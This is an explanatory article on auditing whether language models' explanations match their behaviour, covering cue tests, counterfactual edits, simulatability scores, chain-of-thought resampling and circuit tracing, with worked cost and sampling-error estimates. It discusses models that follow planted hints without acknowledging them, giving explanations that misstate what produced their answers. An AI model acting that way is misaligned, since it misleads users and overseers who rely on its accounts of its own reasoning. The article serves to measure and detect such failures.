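# Checking model explanations on thousands of prompts: cost, sampling and run-to-run variance

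## What does it mean to check an explanation against behaviour?

An explanation audit tests whether a language model behaves as an explanation of its output implies. A model computes each output using a very large number of learned numerical values, called weights, and nobody can simply read the reasons for an answer off them. Users ask for an explanation instead, but it may be wrong, whether the model writes it or researchers derive it from the model's internals. To check the explanation, an auditor works out what the model should do on another prompt if the explanation is true, then runs the model on that prompt to see whether it does.

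Researchers often build such audits in an interactive notebook, a document in which one person writes code, runs it piece by piece and reads the results. A few dozen prompts are enough to show that a check works, but finding out how often a model's explanations fail takes many more. Using thousands of prompts raises questions of money, statistics and judgement that hardly come up when one person can read everything.

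### Explanations and faithfulness

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "explanation" to mean an account of why and how a model produced a particular output. In a self-explanation, the target model (the model whose behaviour is in question) accounts for its own output in words. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Researchers first asked for this text because it improved the answers, and later also used it as an explanation. Other explanations come from outside the model, as when a researcher studies its network and claims that one part of it, called a circuit, produces a given behaviour.

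An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst outcome. Asking readers whether an explanation sounds right cannot settle whether it is faithful, because readers who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. They can still compare the explanation with what the model went on to do.

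Barez and colleagues break faithfulness into four conditions. The stated steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing one with its negation would make a difference to the answer. The conclusion must depend on those steps and not on something left out. The account must be complete, meaning that it discloses the critical causes, though not every internal operation. And it should be sound by the ordinary standards of reasoning. The last condition is awkward because a model can reason badly and describe that reasoning accurately, and Barez and colleagues concede that the condition is not strict. They illustrate the second condition with a right triangle whose legs are 5 and 12 cm. A model works out the hypotenuse, 13 cm, and adds up the perimeter, 30 cm. If the prompt also falsely stated that the three sides add up to 32 cm, a model might copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning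 that line and leave the rest of the derivation unchanged, in which case the written steps would not be the reason for the answer.

Behavioural tests cannot observe any of this directly, because there is no record of the model's true reasons to compare the explanation with. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, conclude that the existing tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with one another. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports the same gap: such tests do not establish that one internal computation produces both the answer and the explanation. The objection is a good one, but it applies more to passes than to failures. A model can pass even if separate processes produce its answers and its explanations, but if its behaviour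 contradicts the explanation and the test itself was clean, something is wrong with the explanation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, openly accept the narrower reading and treat an explanation as a claim about behaviour, not about internal computation. On that reading, a mismatch is a prompt on which behaviour contradicts the explanation, and the mismatch rate is the share of checked prompts that are mismatches.

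### One verdict and a rate

An audit of one prompt shows whether the model behaved as its explanation implied on that prompt. A failure is enough to refute the claim that a model's explanations are always faithful, but few people hold that claim. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that every explanation simplifies, so a search for counterexamples will always find some input on which the explanation departs from the model's reasoning. They ask instead for degrees of faithfulness, for a given model and task or for a given region of possible inputs.

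A degree of this kind describes a population of prompts, meaning all the prompts about which someone wants to draw a conclusion, such as every question that patients will ask a clinic's assistant next year. Nobody can check them all. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposes treating the questions in any test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The test score is then an estimate of the score on the whole population, and *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for such tests, calls that estimate noisy.

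A single verdict is also less reliable than it looks, because models usually pick their words partly at random. The same prompt can yield a different answer, and a different explanation, the next time. For this reason, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, warn against treating one run (one sampled response) as definitive evidence about faithfulness.

### The main kinds of check

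A cue test plants a hint in the prompt and asks whether a model that follows the hint acknowledges it. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) used cues such as reordering the options in worked multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. In the version studied in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), the model answers each question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer. The test counts only influenced cases, in which the model switches from its first answer to the hinted one. The judge (the program, model or person that decides whether explanation and behaviour agree) then reads the chain of thought and records a mismatch if the text does not acknowledge the hint. Some judges accept a bare mention, while others require the text to treat the hint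 as a reason for the answer.

A counterfactual edit changes something in the prompt to see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Atanasova and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a version that catches causes the explanation left out. The auditor inserts a word into the prompt, such as an adjective before a noun, and runs the model again. If the answer changes and the new explanation does not mention the inserted word, that is a mismatch. Karvonen and colleagues instead edit the feature that the explanation names, which catches causes it wrongly included. Suppose a model misstates the range of a random-number function whose parameters are named "max" and "min", and the explanation is that those names misled it. Renaming them "a" and "b" should then remove the error. Karvonen and colleagues collect 30 responses to each version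 of a prompt and compare how often the behaviour occurs. They count an edit as effective if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moves by at most 15.

In a test of counterfactual simulatability, a person or a second model reads the explanation and predicts what the target model will do on another prompt. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives a simple example. A model answers that dolphins swim, "because all aquatic animals swim". A reader will expect it to answer that starfish swim too, so an answer of no is a mismatch. Some prompts allow no prediction, since an explanation about dolphins doesn't help a reader predict an answer about tax law. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) calls such prompts unsimulatable, and measures an explanation's precision (how often the predictions are correct)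 separately from its generality.

Forecasts can also come true for reasons that have nothing to do with the explanation, because a good predictor often guesses right without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore have the predictor forecast each answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. Their measure, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes on balance:

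NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 85%, they remove 5 of the 20 percentage points of error, and the NSG is 25%. A negative value means the explanations misled the predictor more often than they helped. The NSG is calculated over a set of prompts, since a single prompt yields only a right or wrong forecast.

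Resampling can be used to check chains of thought. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, cut the reasoning just before a chosen sentence, let the model write the rest again, and repeat this about 100 times. They then compare the answers that follow the original sentence with those that follow a replacement with a different meaning. If the text presents the sentence as a reason but the proportions of answers barely change without it, the stated reason had little effect on the answer, and the explanation does not match the behaviour. Because a model may write the same idea again later, they also keep resampling until the idea does not reappear. Resampling addresses a slightly different question from editing the prompt. Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, distinguish explanatory faithfulness, whether an explanation reflects how the model decided,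 from causal faithfulness, which also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning and so is possible only for text that comes before the answer.

Intervening on internal components requires access to the model's weights and intermediate values. Suppose an explanation locates the influence of a patient's age in one component of the network. The auditor runs the model on two descriptions that differ only in age, copies that component's values from one run into the other (activation patching), and compares the result with the original answer. If the answer does not move towards the other patient's, the behaviour contradicts the explanation. Sun describes a variant for self-explanations, in which researchers alter internal states and compare the effect on the answer with the effect on the explanation. If only one changes, the two probably have different sources. These methods matter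 most when a model reaches its answer by a shortcut but writes a coherent textbook derivation, a failure that Barez and colleagues say only access to the internals can detect.

### An example with 40 prompts

Suppose an auditor has 40 short patient descriptions and a model that judges from each whether the patient has heart disease. For each description, the model gives an answer and names the feature that decided it, such as the patient's age. The auditor changes only that feature and runs the model again. A judge then decides whether the change in the answer, or the lack of one, fits the explanation. If age decided the answer, changing it from 71 to 35 should change the answer; if the answer stays the same, the judge will usually record a mismatch. The auditor ends up with 80 responses and 40 verdicts. If 12 of the verdicts are mismatches, the mismatch rate is 30%.

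The 30% is only an estimate. If the auditor had drawn a different 40 patients from the same population, the count might have been 9 or 15. The standard error is the typical amount by which such an estimate misses the true rate because of chance in the sampling. For yes-or-no verdicts, Miller gives it as the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed rate and n is the number of prompts. Here that is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 40), or about 7 percentage points.

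A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, in this case from about 16% to about 44%. The 95% means that if many auditors each drew their own 40 prompts and computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate, though the formula is only approximate with so few prompts. The interval here is wide enough to include both occasional failure and failure nearly half the time. The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent random draws from the population and that every verdict is correct.

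### From 40 prompts to 4,000

With 4,000 prompts and the same 30%, the interval would shrink to roughly 29% to 31%. Four things can go wrong in producing that estimate.

1. The bill grows. Each prompt needs two responses and a verdict, and checks that reach into the model's internals need computing time besides. If a person takes one minute per verdict, 40 prompts fill most of an hour and 4,000 fill about 67 hours.
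2. The noise of single runs remains. A model that wavers on a patient may change its answer with no edit at all, and the check will then credit the edit with the change. Adding prompts does not remove this error, since each new prompt brings its own.
3. The choice of prompts starts to matter in a new way. One person can pick 40 by hand and know why each is there. Four thousand have to come from somewhere, such as a log of real conversations, a public test set or a program that fills in templates, and the rate describes that source. Many of them may also be near copies of one another, in which case they carry less information than their number suggests.
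4. The judge changes. The person who read all 40 cases hands over to a program or a second model, whose mistakes tend to run in one direction. If the true rate is 30% and the new judge overlooks a fifth of the mismatches, while raising no false alarms, the audit will report about 24%, with an interval from 23% to 25% that leaves out the true value.

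## What does a check cost when it only queries the model?

Companies that host language models charge by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. They set one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for the tokens it writes (output). If an audit only sends prompts and reads answers, the auditor can work out the bill before starting. For N prompts, E edited versions of each prompt and R runs of every version, it comes to

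cost = N × (R × c + E × R × c + J)

where c is the price of one run and J is the price of all the judging for one prompt. The term R × c pays for the answers to the original prompt, and E × R × c pays for the answers to its edited versions. Edits and runs multiply each other, so the bill can grow quickly. With one edit and one run the model answers twice per prompt, but with 10 edits and 30 runs it answers 330 times.

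### The heart-disease audit at current prices

This example uses the same 40 patient descriptions, with one edit each and one run of each version. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens in autumn 2026. Suppose a description with its instructions is 1,000 tokens long, and the model's answer and explanation total 300. The judge, here the same model, reads 1,500 tokens and writes 100.

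- One answer costs $0.002 for reading and $0.003 for writing, or $0.005.
- One verdict costs $0.003 for reading and $0.001 for writing, or $0.004.
- One check needs two answers and a verdict, so it costs $0.014.

All 40 checks cost 56 cents. The price rises if the model writes a chain of thought before answering, because the customer pays for that text as output. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, a check costs $0.114 and all 40 cost $4.56, more than nine-tenths of which is for output.

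Suppose a check runs the original and edited versions of 4,000 prompts 10 times each, and the judge compares each original answer with one edited answer. The model produces 80,000 answers and the judge 40,000 verdicts, which costs $560 with short answers and $4,560 with reasoning. A person who needs a minute per verdict would take 667 hours to do the judging, and the wages would exceed either bill.

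The cost depends heavily on the model. If the token counts stay the same, the $560 audit costs $28 with Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, and $2,240 with the much larger Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 per million tokens, so the same audit would cost $2,800, or $22,800 with reasoning. The auditor can choose a cheaper judge but not a cheaper target model, since the audit is checking that particular model's explanations.

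### How many calls published designs make

Tests of simulatability add little to this cost. Mayne and colleagues drew 1,000 samples from each of seven datasets, which gave them 7,000 pairs of similar questions. For every pair, five predictor models each made the two forecasts that the NSG requires, for a total of 7,000 × 5 × 2 = 70,000 predictions per target model. Each target gave at most 14,000 answers. At the prices in the example, the answers would cost $70, and the predictions would cost $280 if each costs as much as a verdict. The actual cost was probably lower because most of the predictors were small models. Across all 18 target models, the study needed 1.26 million predictions. Each target answered each question only once, so more runs would multiply the total cost.

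Some methods query the model to build the explanation itself. LIME, a widely used one, makes many altered copies of a prompt, records the model's answer to each, and fits a simple formula that gives every part of the prompt a weight. An auditor can then test whether the formula predicts the model's answers to altered prompts. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of altered copies at 1,000 per explanation. Explaining 50 examples takes 50,000 queries, which the paper prices at over $100 with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Budget-Friendly Model-Agnostic Explanation Generation for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2025), assumed 5,000 copies of 1,000 tokens each, or $12.50 per explanation at GPT-4o's $2.50 per million input tokens. The two estimates differ mainly in the number of copies, which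 the auditor chooses. Nearly all the cost is for input, since the model may need only a word to answer a classification question.

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, an automated pipeline that looks for unexpected behaviours in a model's responses and then investigates their causes. They report that each investigation tests 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. With 30 responses to the original prompt and 30 to each edited version, that takes 180 to 480 responses. The more thorough setting, which they used to produce evaluation data, tests about 10 to 15 edits and so needs about 330 to 480 responses. A second model also reads every response and answers a fixed yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the response misstates the range of a function.

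Karvonen and colleagues also itemise the cost of using Claude Opus 4.6, which screened the responses, ran the investigations and verified the results. For each investigation in the evaluation data, screening cost $0.20, the investigation itself $0.96 and verification $0.75, for a total of about $1.90. A run with 1,736 investigations cost about $3,300. For training data, they reduced the cost to about $0.90 per investigation by trying fewer edits, collecting 10 responses per version and verifying each result once instead of five times. They ran 28,330 of these investigations and spent about $26,000.

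Those sums leave out the cost of the target model's responses, which the researchers generated on their own servers, and of the model that answers the yes-or-no questions. An auditor who bought 330 to 480 responses at the example price of half a cent each would pay another $1.65 to $2.40 per investigation, roughly doubling the bill. In one variant, the researchers also hosted the investigating model themselves. They gave no cost for it because that depends heavily on how the model is deployed and how much earlier work the server can reuse.

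Resampling a chain of thought takes far more compute than any of this. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked for the sentences in a model's reasoning that steer it to its answer. They resampled the reasoning from every sentence, generating 100 completions (rollouts) each time. The rollouts that continue after one sentence can also serve as the comparison for the next, so 100 per sentence are enough.

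The reasoning texts in that study averaged 144.2 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so a single text needs about 14,400 rollouts. If the average rollout is half as long as a text, that comes to about 30 million output tokens, or about $300 at $10 per million. Bogdan and colleagues used an open model with 14 billion parameters, so they did not pay that price. They still analysed only 20 texts, two for each of 10 mathematics problems, which took about 288,000 rollouts.

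Du, Hoyle and colleagues applied the same idea to many more responses in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). They split each response into steps at its blank lines and ran 50 rollouts at every step to see how the chance of reaching the original answer changed. For each of three small models, they analysed 1,800 responses, ten to each of 180 questions. The responses had from a few dozen to more than 100 steps; if each had 50, that would be 4.5 million rollouts per model.

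The table's costs for these designs assume prices of $2 and $10 per million tokens. The dollar figures are calculated, except for the $1.90 for Opus in the CHIVE row, which Karvonen and colleagues report. That row leaves out the cost of the model that answers the yes-or-no questions.

| Design | Calls per prompt | Price per prompt | Price of 4,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit, one run of each version | 2 answers, 1 verdict | $0.014 | $56 |
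| NSG, as in Mayne and colleagues | 2 answers, 10 predictions | $0.05 | $200 |
| LIME, as in Liu and colleagues and its earlier version | 1,000 to 5,000 one-word answers | $2 to $10 | $8,000 to $40,000 |
| CHIVE, as in Karvonen and colleagues | 330 to 480 answers, plus the work of Opus | $3.55 to $4.30 | $14,200 to $17,200 |
| Resampling, as in Bogdan and colleagues | about 14,400 rollouts | about $300 | about $1.2 million |

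A single researcher could pay for the first two designs at this scale. Few projects could afford to resample 4,000 chains of thought sentence by sentence, even with good statistical reasons to do so.

### Prompts that produce no verdict

The table assumes that every prompt produces a usable result. In a cue test, a result is usable only if the hint changed the answer, so most prompts may not produce one. The share that do is called the yield, and the number of prompts to run is the number of usable results needed divided by the yield. If the yield is 5%, an auditor who wants 400 usable results must run 400 / 0.05 = 8,000 prompts.

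The model answers each of those prompts twice, once without the hint and once with it, for a total of 16,000 answers. A cue test examines the chain of thought, so each answer costs the higher price of $0.055, and all of them cost $880. The judge reads only the 400 usable cases, and its verdicts add less than $6 even at 5,000 tokens of reasoning per case. Each usable case therefore costs about $2.20, compared with about $0.12 if every prompt had yielded a usable case.

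The 5% is an assumption, and the cost depends heavily on it. The answers would cost $220 at 20% and $4,400 at 1%. Mayne and colleagues argue that better models follow planted cues less often. If they are right, the same test will cost more with each new model, even if the price per token stays the same.

An answer can also switch by chance, and ruling that out costs more. Macar and colleagues asked a model each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with one. They kept 40 problems on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. At $0.055 per answer, this screening would cost $11 for every question, including those that fail it. They then searched the responses by hand for one chain of thought per problem that followed the hint without mentioning it. The provider's bill would not include that labor.

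Designs without a planted cue also have a yield. Bogdan and colleagues needed mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so they had it attempt 1,000 problems ten times each to find the 10 they used. If a model nearly always gives the same answer, there is little variation for resampling to measure.

Karvonen and colleagues started each evaluation run with 4,714 prompts from real conversations. The target model gave 30 responses to each, or 141,420 in total, before any edits were tried. After the investigations and several quality filters, 1,294 usable test items remained from the run on Gemma-3-27B and 1,076 from the run on the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Each item states that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. Each run spent about $3,300 on Opus, so an item cost about $2.55 for the smaller model and $3.07 for the larger one. Karvonen and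 colleagues attribute the difference to more capable models showing fewer behaviours with a concrete cause. Mayne and colleagues expect a larger effect in the same direction for cue tests.

An auditor can avoid some of the waste by running the prompt without the hint first. If the model already chooses the option the hint would recommend, a hinted run cannot show a switch, so the auditor can point the hint at another wrong option or skip the second run. A more forceful hint would also produce more switches, but the audit would then measure how models explain themselves under forceful hints, which may not be what the auditor wanted to learn.

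### Savings that leave the measurement unchanged

The easiest way to save money is to submit requests in batches that can be processed later, for which Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price. The model and the prompt stay the same, so there is no reason to expect different answers. Batch prices cut the audit of 4,000 prompts from $560 to $280, or from $4,560 to $2,280 with reasoning. They suit checks in which the auditor knows all the prompts in advance. When an investigating model chooses each edit based on the last result, each request has to wait for the one before, so Karvonen and colleagues priced screening and verification at batch rates but the investigations at the full rate.

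Prompt caching saves money when many requests begin with the same text. The provider stores its processed version of that text and charges less to reuse it. For Sonnet 5.5, ordinary input costs $2 per million tokens, storing text for five minutes costs $2.50, and each later use costs $0.10. If the model answers the same 1,000-token prompt 10 times and the provider caches prompts that short, reading the prompt costs about $0.003 in total instead of $0.02.

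Caching saves a smaller share of the price when answers are long, because the discount applies only to input. With short answers, it lowers the price of the 10 runs from $0.050 to about $0.033. With 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, it lowers the price from $0.55 to about $0.53. Anthropic lets customers combine the two discounts. If every repeated prompt is read from the cache, the audit of 4,000 prompts then costs about $214 with short answers and $2,214 with reasoning.

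Caching helps most when a model rereads a long text many times. In CHIVE, the investigating model receives the whole history of its investigation again at every turn, about 470,000 input tokens in all. About 80% of them came from the cache, which reduced the price of the investigation stage from about $2.60 to $0.96. Caching also helps with resampling a chain of thought, because all 100 rollouts at a sentence start from the same text. In the calculation for *Thought Anchors*, the rollouts would read about 30 million tokens, which would cost about $60 at the normal price and $3 to $4 with caching. Caching would not reduce the $300 cost of writing the rollouts.

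LIME gains much less from caching because a cache can reuse a prompt only up to the first word that differs, and LIME may alter words anywhere. The later the edit, the more of the prompt the cache can reuse. But moving the patient's age to the last line to take advantage of this would be a mistake, because the age might affect the model's answer differently there.

A self-hosted model can process a prompt once and generate several responses from it. Karvonen and colleagues had a verification judge score each investigation five times. When they paid Anthropic for the scores, they had to resend a prompt of about 42,000 tokens for each one. Hosting the judge themselves let them get all five scores from a single request, which took little more compute than getting one.

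Auditors can also reuse answers by comparing every edit with the same runs of the original prompt, as the cost formula already assumes. With 10 edits and 30 runs of each prompt, this takes 330 answers instead of the 600 needed if each edit had its own comparison runs. Reuse doesn't change the measured effects on average, but if the original runs happen to be unusual, all 10 comparisons err in the same direction.

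The NSG offers a larger saving of this kind. Without the explanation, a predictor sees only the two questions and the target model's answer to the first. The study by Mayne and colleagues allowed only two possible answers, so target models that gave the same answer to the first question could share a forecast, as long as the prompt does not name the target. Across 18 models, sharing would reduce the forecasts made without explanations from 630,000 to at most 70,000.

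### Savings that change the measurement

Other methods save more compute, but they change what the result means. Bogdan and colleagues tried a method that uses much less compute to find the important sentences in a chain of thought. They stopped the model after each sentence and added a phrase that made it give its final answer at once, again 100 times. Each answer takes a few tokens, compared with about 2,100 for a full rollout. By this measure, calculations seemed to matter most, whereas full resampling gave more weight to sentences in which the model makes a plan or doubts an earlier step.

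The two results differ because a model that has to answer immediately cannot write the sentences that would have come later. Suppose a plan early in the text reliably leads to a calculation that produces the answer. If the auditor stops the model right after the plan, the model can't yet give the answer, so the plan looks unimportant. Once the calculation appears, the method attributes the answer entirely to it. Forcing an immediate answer correctly measures how much the model could answer at each point, but it doesn't measure a sentence's influence on the finished response.

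Running fewer rollouts mostly adds noise to a simple average, but it does more damage when the check applies a threshold. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, count an edit as ineffective if the measured rate of a behaviour stays within 15 percentage points. Suppose an edit has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time. With 30 responses per version, chance alone will move the measured rate by more than 15 points in about a quarter of comparisons. With 10 responses, it will do so in about half, so the check would miss many ineffective edits. It would be better to save money on the verification scores. Karvonen and colleagues use five but think one is probably enough, which would save $0.60 of the $1.90.

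Macar and colleagues spread their rollouts differently when they studied how a model judges résumés. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version of a résumé and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and measured each group's average effect. This takes a hundredth as many rollouts per chain of thought as resampling 100 times from each sentence. The method can show that calling a candidate overqualified tends to lead to a rejection, but it can't establish that the remark decided a particular case. It therefore suits an audit of the model's general behavior better than a check of a single explanation.

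Reasoning makes up most of the bill, so limiting it to 1,000 tokens instead of 5,000 would cut the cost of the 4,000-prompt audit from $4,560 to $1,360. But if users get the model with its full reasoning, the audit no longer covers the model they use. The shorter reasoning may lead to a different answer, and it is not the explanation the auditor meant to check.

Leaving out long texts also limits what the results cover. Karvonen and colleagues dropped conversations of more than 8,000 characters to keep costs down, so their results describe only short and medium-length ones. Du and colleagues tested long reasoning, where responses ran from hundreds of steps to more than a thousand, on only the smallest of their three models and three of their six sets of problems. They also excluded responses with more than 600 steps, so their findings do not cover the longest 19%, where a reader would have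 the most trouble telling which steps mattered.

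## What does it cost to trace the model's internal computation for each prompt?

An outside auditor can check a model's internals only if its weights are free to download. The auditor pays for graphics processor (GPU) time instead of tokens, and often for an expert's time.

The amount of computation depends mostly on how many times the network has to run. In a forward pass, the model processes the prompt and produces probabilities for the next token. A backward pass starts from the output and calculates gradients, which measure how much a small change in each internal value would affect the output. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass.

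### Patching one component

Activation patching can put a number on one component's contribution to an answer. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, illustrate the set-up with verb agreement. A clean prompt, "The book on the table", calls for a singular verb, and a corrupted one, "The books on the table", calls for a plural. They measure the model's preference as

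M = probability of singular verbs − probability of plural verbs

The auditor then takes four steps, shown here with invented values:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the values, or activations, that each component produces. M is 0.6.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. M is −0.5.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the stored clean one. M rises to −0.1.
4. Compare the results. The clean prompt raises M by 1.1 in total, and this one component restored 0.4 of that, or about 36%.

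Copying in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, is also possible, and the two versions can disagree.

If an explanation already names the component, checking it takes only three forward passes per pair of prompts, or 3,000 for 1,000 pairs. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per pass, that is 30 seconds of computing.

Checking a whole circuit takes no more passes. Wu and colleagues hold every connection outside the circuit at its corrupted value and let the connections inside it respond to the clean prompt. They divide the resulting change in M by the change in the full model. If M reaches 0.5 in the example, the circuit reproduces 1.0 of the full model's change of 1.1, a faithfulness of 91%.

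Writing the prompt pairs may take more effort than running them. The two prompts usually need the same number of tokens, so that every position has a counterpart, and they should differ only in what the auditor wants to test. Templates can produce thousands of such pairs, but a prompt from a real conversation doesn't come with a matching second prompt. Wu and colleagues used about 10,000 examples per task.

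### Searching for a whole circuit

Tracing takes far more computation when nobody knows in advance which parts of the model matter. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for this work, has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position. Every component can take the output of the components before it as input, and each such connection is called an edge. An attention head has three inputs, so it has three edges from each earlier component.

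This layout determines the number of edges. If the first layer is layer 0, a head in layer *l* can read 1 + 13*l* earlier outputs, which come from the encoded prompt and the 13 components in each earlier layer. The MLP can also read the 12 heads in its own layer, and the final output can read the encoded prompt and every component.

- The heads have 36 inputs per layer. Over all 12 layers, they have 36 × 870 = 31,320 edges.
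- The MLPs have 1,014 edges.
- The final output has 157.

There are 32,491 edges in total. A plain implementation of patching runs the network twice for every edge, once on the clean prompt to get the edge's value and once on the corrupted prompt with that value in place. The search therefore takes 2 × edges × prompt pairs forward passes. That is 64,982 passes for one pair and about 65 million for 1,000 pairs, or 180 hours at 10 milliseconds per pass. Storing the clean values, as in step 1, roughly halves the number of passes.

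Edge attribution patching replaces all of this with an estimate. For each edge, it calculates

score = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

where the gradient comes from the corrupted prompt. An activation consists of many numbers, so the method does this for each number and adds up the results. It needs a forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, however many edges there are. For 1,000 pairs, that is 3,000 passes, which take about 40 seconds in the example.

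The estimate's advantage over an exact search grows with model size. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 25 heads each, or 2,235,025 edges by the same count. An exact search over 1,000 pairs would take about 4.5 billion passes, while the estimate would still take 3,000.

The estimate is a first-order approximation, so it assumes the output changes at a constant rate from the corrupted value to the clean one. Suppose an edge's activation goes from 0 to 4, and M rises steadily by 0.3 over the first unit and then stays flat. The gradient at the start is 0.3, so the method predicts a change of 1.2, four times the true one. The method can also miss an edge if the output barely responds at first and then responds strongly.

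A refinement called EAP-IG divides the path between the two prompts into several steps and averages the gradients. In the example, four equal steps give the right answer, 0.3, using roughly four times the computing. But most of an activation's change may happen in a single step, so Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by how much the activation changed in that step. This takes no more computing than EAP-IG.

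An auditor can also use the quick estimate to shortlist edges and then patch each one to measure its effect exactly. Patching 200 edges for each of 1,000 pairs would take about 200,000 more passes, or a little over half an hour. Researchers more often average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges as the circuit for a task, though a new set of prompts can produce a different circuit.

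### Building an attribution graph

An auditor who knows that an attention head matters may still not know what it contributes, since one head can play a part in many unrelated behaviours. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore work with features, patterns of internal activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or the state of Texas. They find these features by training a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the model's MLPs but uses only a few features at a time.

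An attribution graph is a map, for one prompt, of which features contributed to the output and through which others. Ameisen and colleagues build it as follows:

1. They run the prompt and record the active features, about a hundred at each token position.
2. They correct for the transcoder's errors on this prompt. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine the positions each head reads from, and the network's scaling factors. The substitute model now gives exactly the same output as the original, and each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones.
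3. They run a backward pass from each feature and each likely output token to calculate those contributions. A feature with an activation of 5 and a connection of strength 0.2 contributes 1.0.
4. They prune the graph. They keep the features that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains.

Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of pruning thresholds arbitrary.

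Step 3 takes most of the computing, and it takes more for longer prompts because they activate proportionally more features, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer*, a software library for making these graphs. A patient description of 1,000 tokens would activate about 100,000 features, and a table of every feature's effect on every other would have 10 billion entries. By default, the library includes at most 7,500 features and handles them in batches of 256, so a graph takes about 30 batches of backward passes.

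A graph also covers only one position in the output. That is enough if the answer to the heart-disease question is a single "yes" or "no", but tracing a 300-token explanation in full would take 300 graphs.

### Reading the graph

The reader starts at the output and works backwards. For each important feature, the interface shows the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely. The reader labels the feature and groups features with similar roles into a supernode. Hanna and colleagues traced "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and found a Texas supernode between Dallas and Austin. This suggests that the model first identifies the state and then its capital.

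The reader then tests the interpretation by changing the features. Hanna and colleagues suppressed the Texas group and activated a California group they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model's top answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

Such tests don't always match the graph this closely. Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. When they suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. When they suppressed the features for the 9, adding 6 to itself would have given 92, but the model answered 91.

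Some of the computation never appears in the graph. Because the method freezes the attention patterns, it can trace information from one position to another but can't explain why the model moved it. Corrections for the transcoder's errors appear as nodes that nobody can interpret. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partly revealing the model's steps. A patient's age may have affected the answer even if it is missing from the graph.

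### What 1,000 graphs would take

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a rough estimate, drawn from practice rather than a timed average, that an experienced reader needs about two hours per prompt. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work, and the 4,000 prompts in the earlier example would take about four years.

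Computing the graphs is a much smaller obstacle. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) traced how Gemma-3-4B, a Google model that accepts images, answers questions about pictures. One graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. A short text prompt should take less time, since each image adds 256 positions.

The 20 minutes don't include producing the examples that make the graph readable. To show what each feature responds to, Yang and colleagues ran the model on a large collection of images and texts, which took 20 GPU-hours for a graph with about 1,000 features. For a picture of a sea otter, they collected 30 more sea otter images because the general collection had not made the features clear enough.

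The table extends these figures to 1,000 prompts, at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour.

| Work | Amount | How often | For 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training transcoders (Yang and colleagues) | 480 GPU-hours | once per model | 480 GPU-hours, $1,440 |
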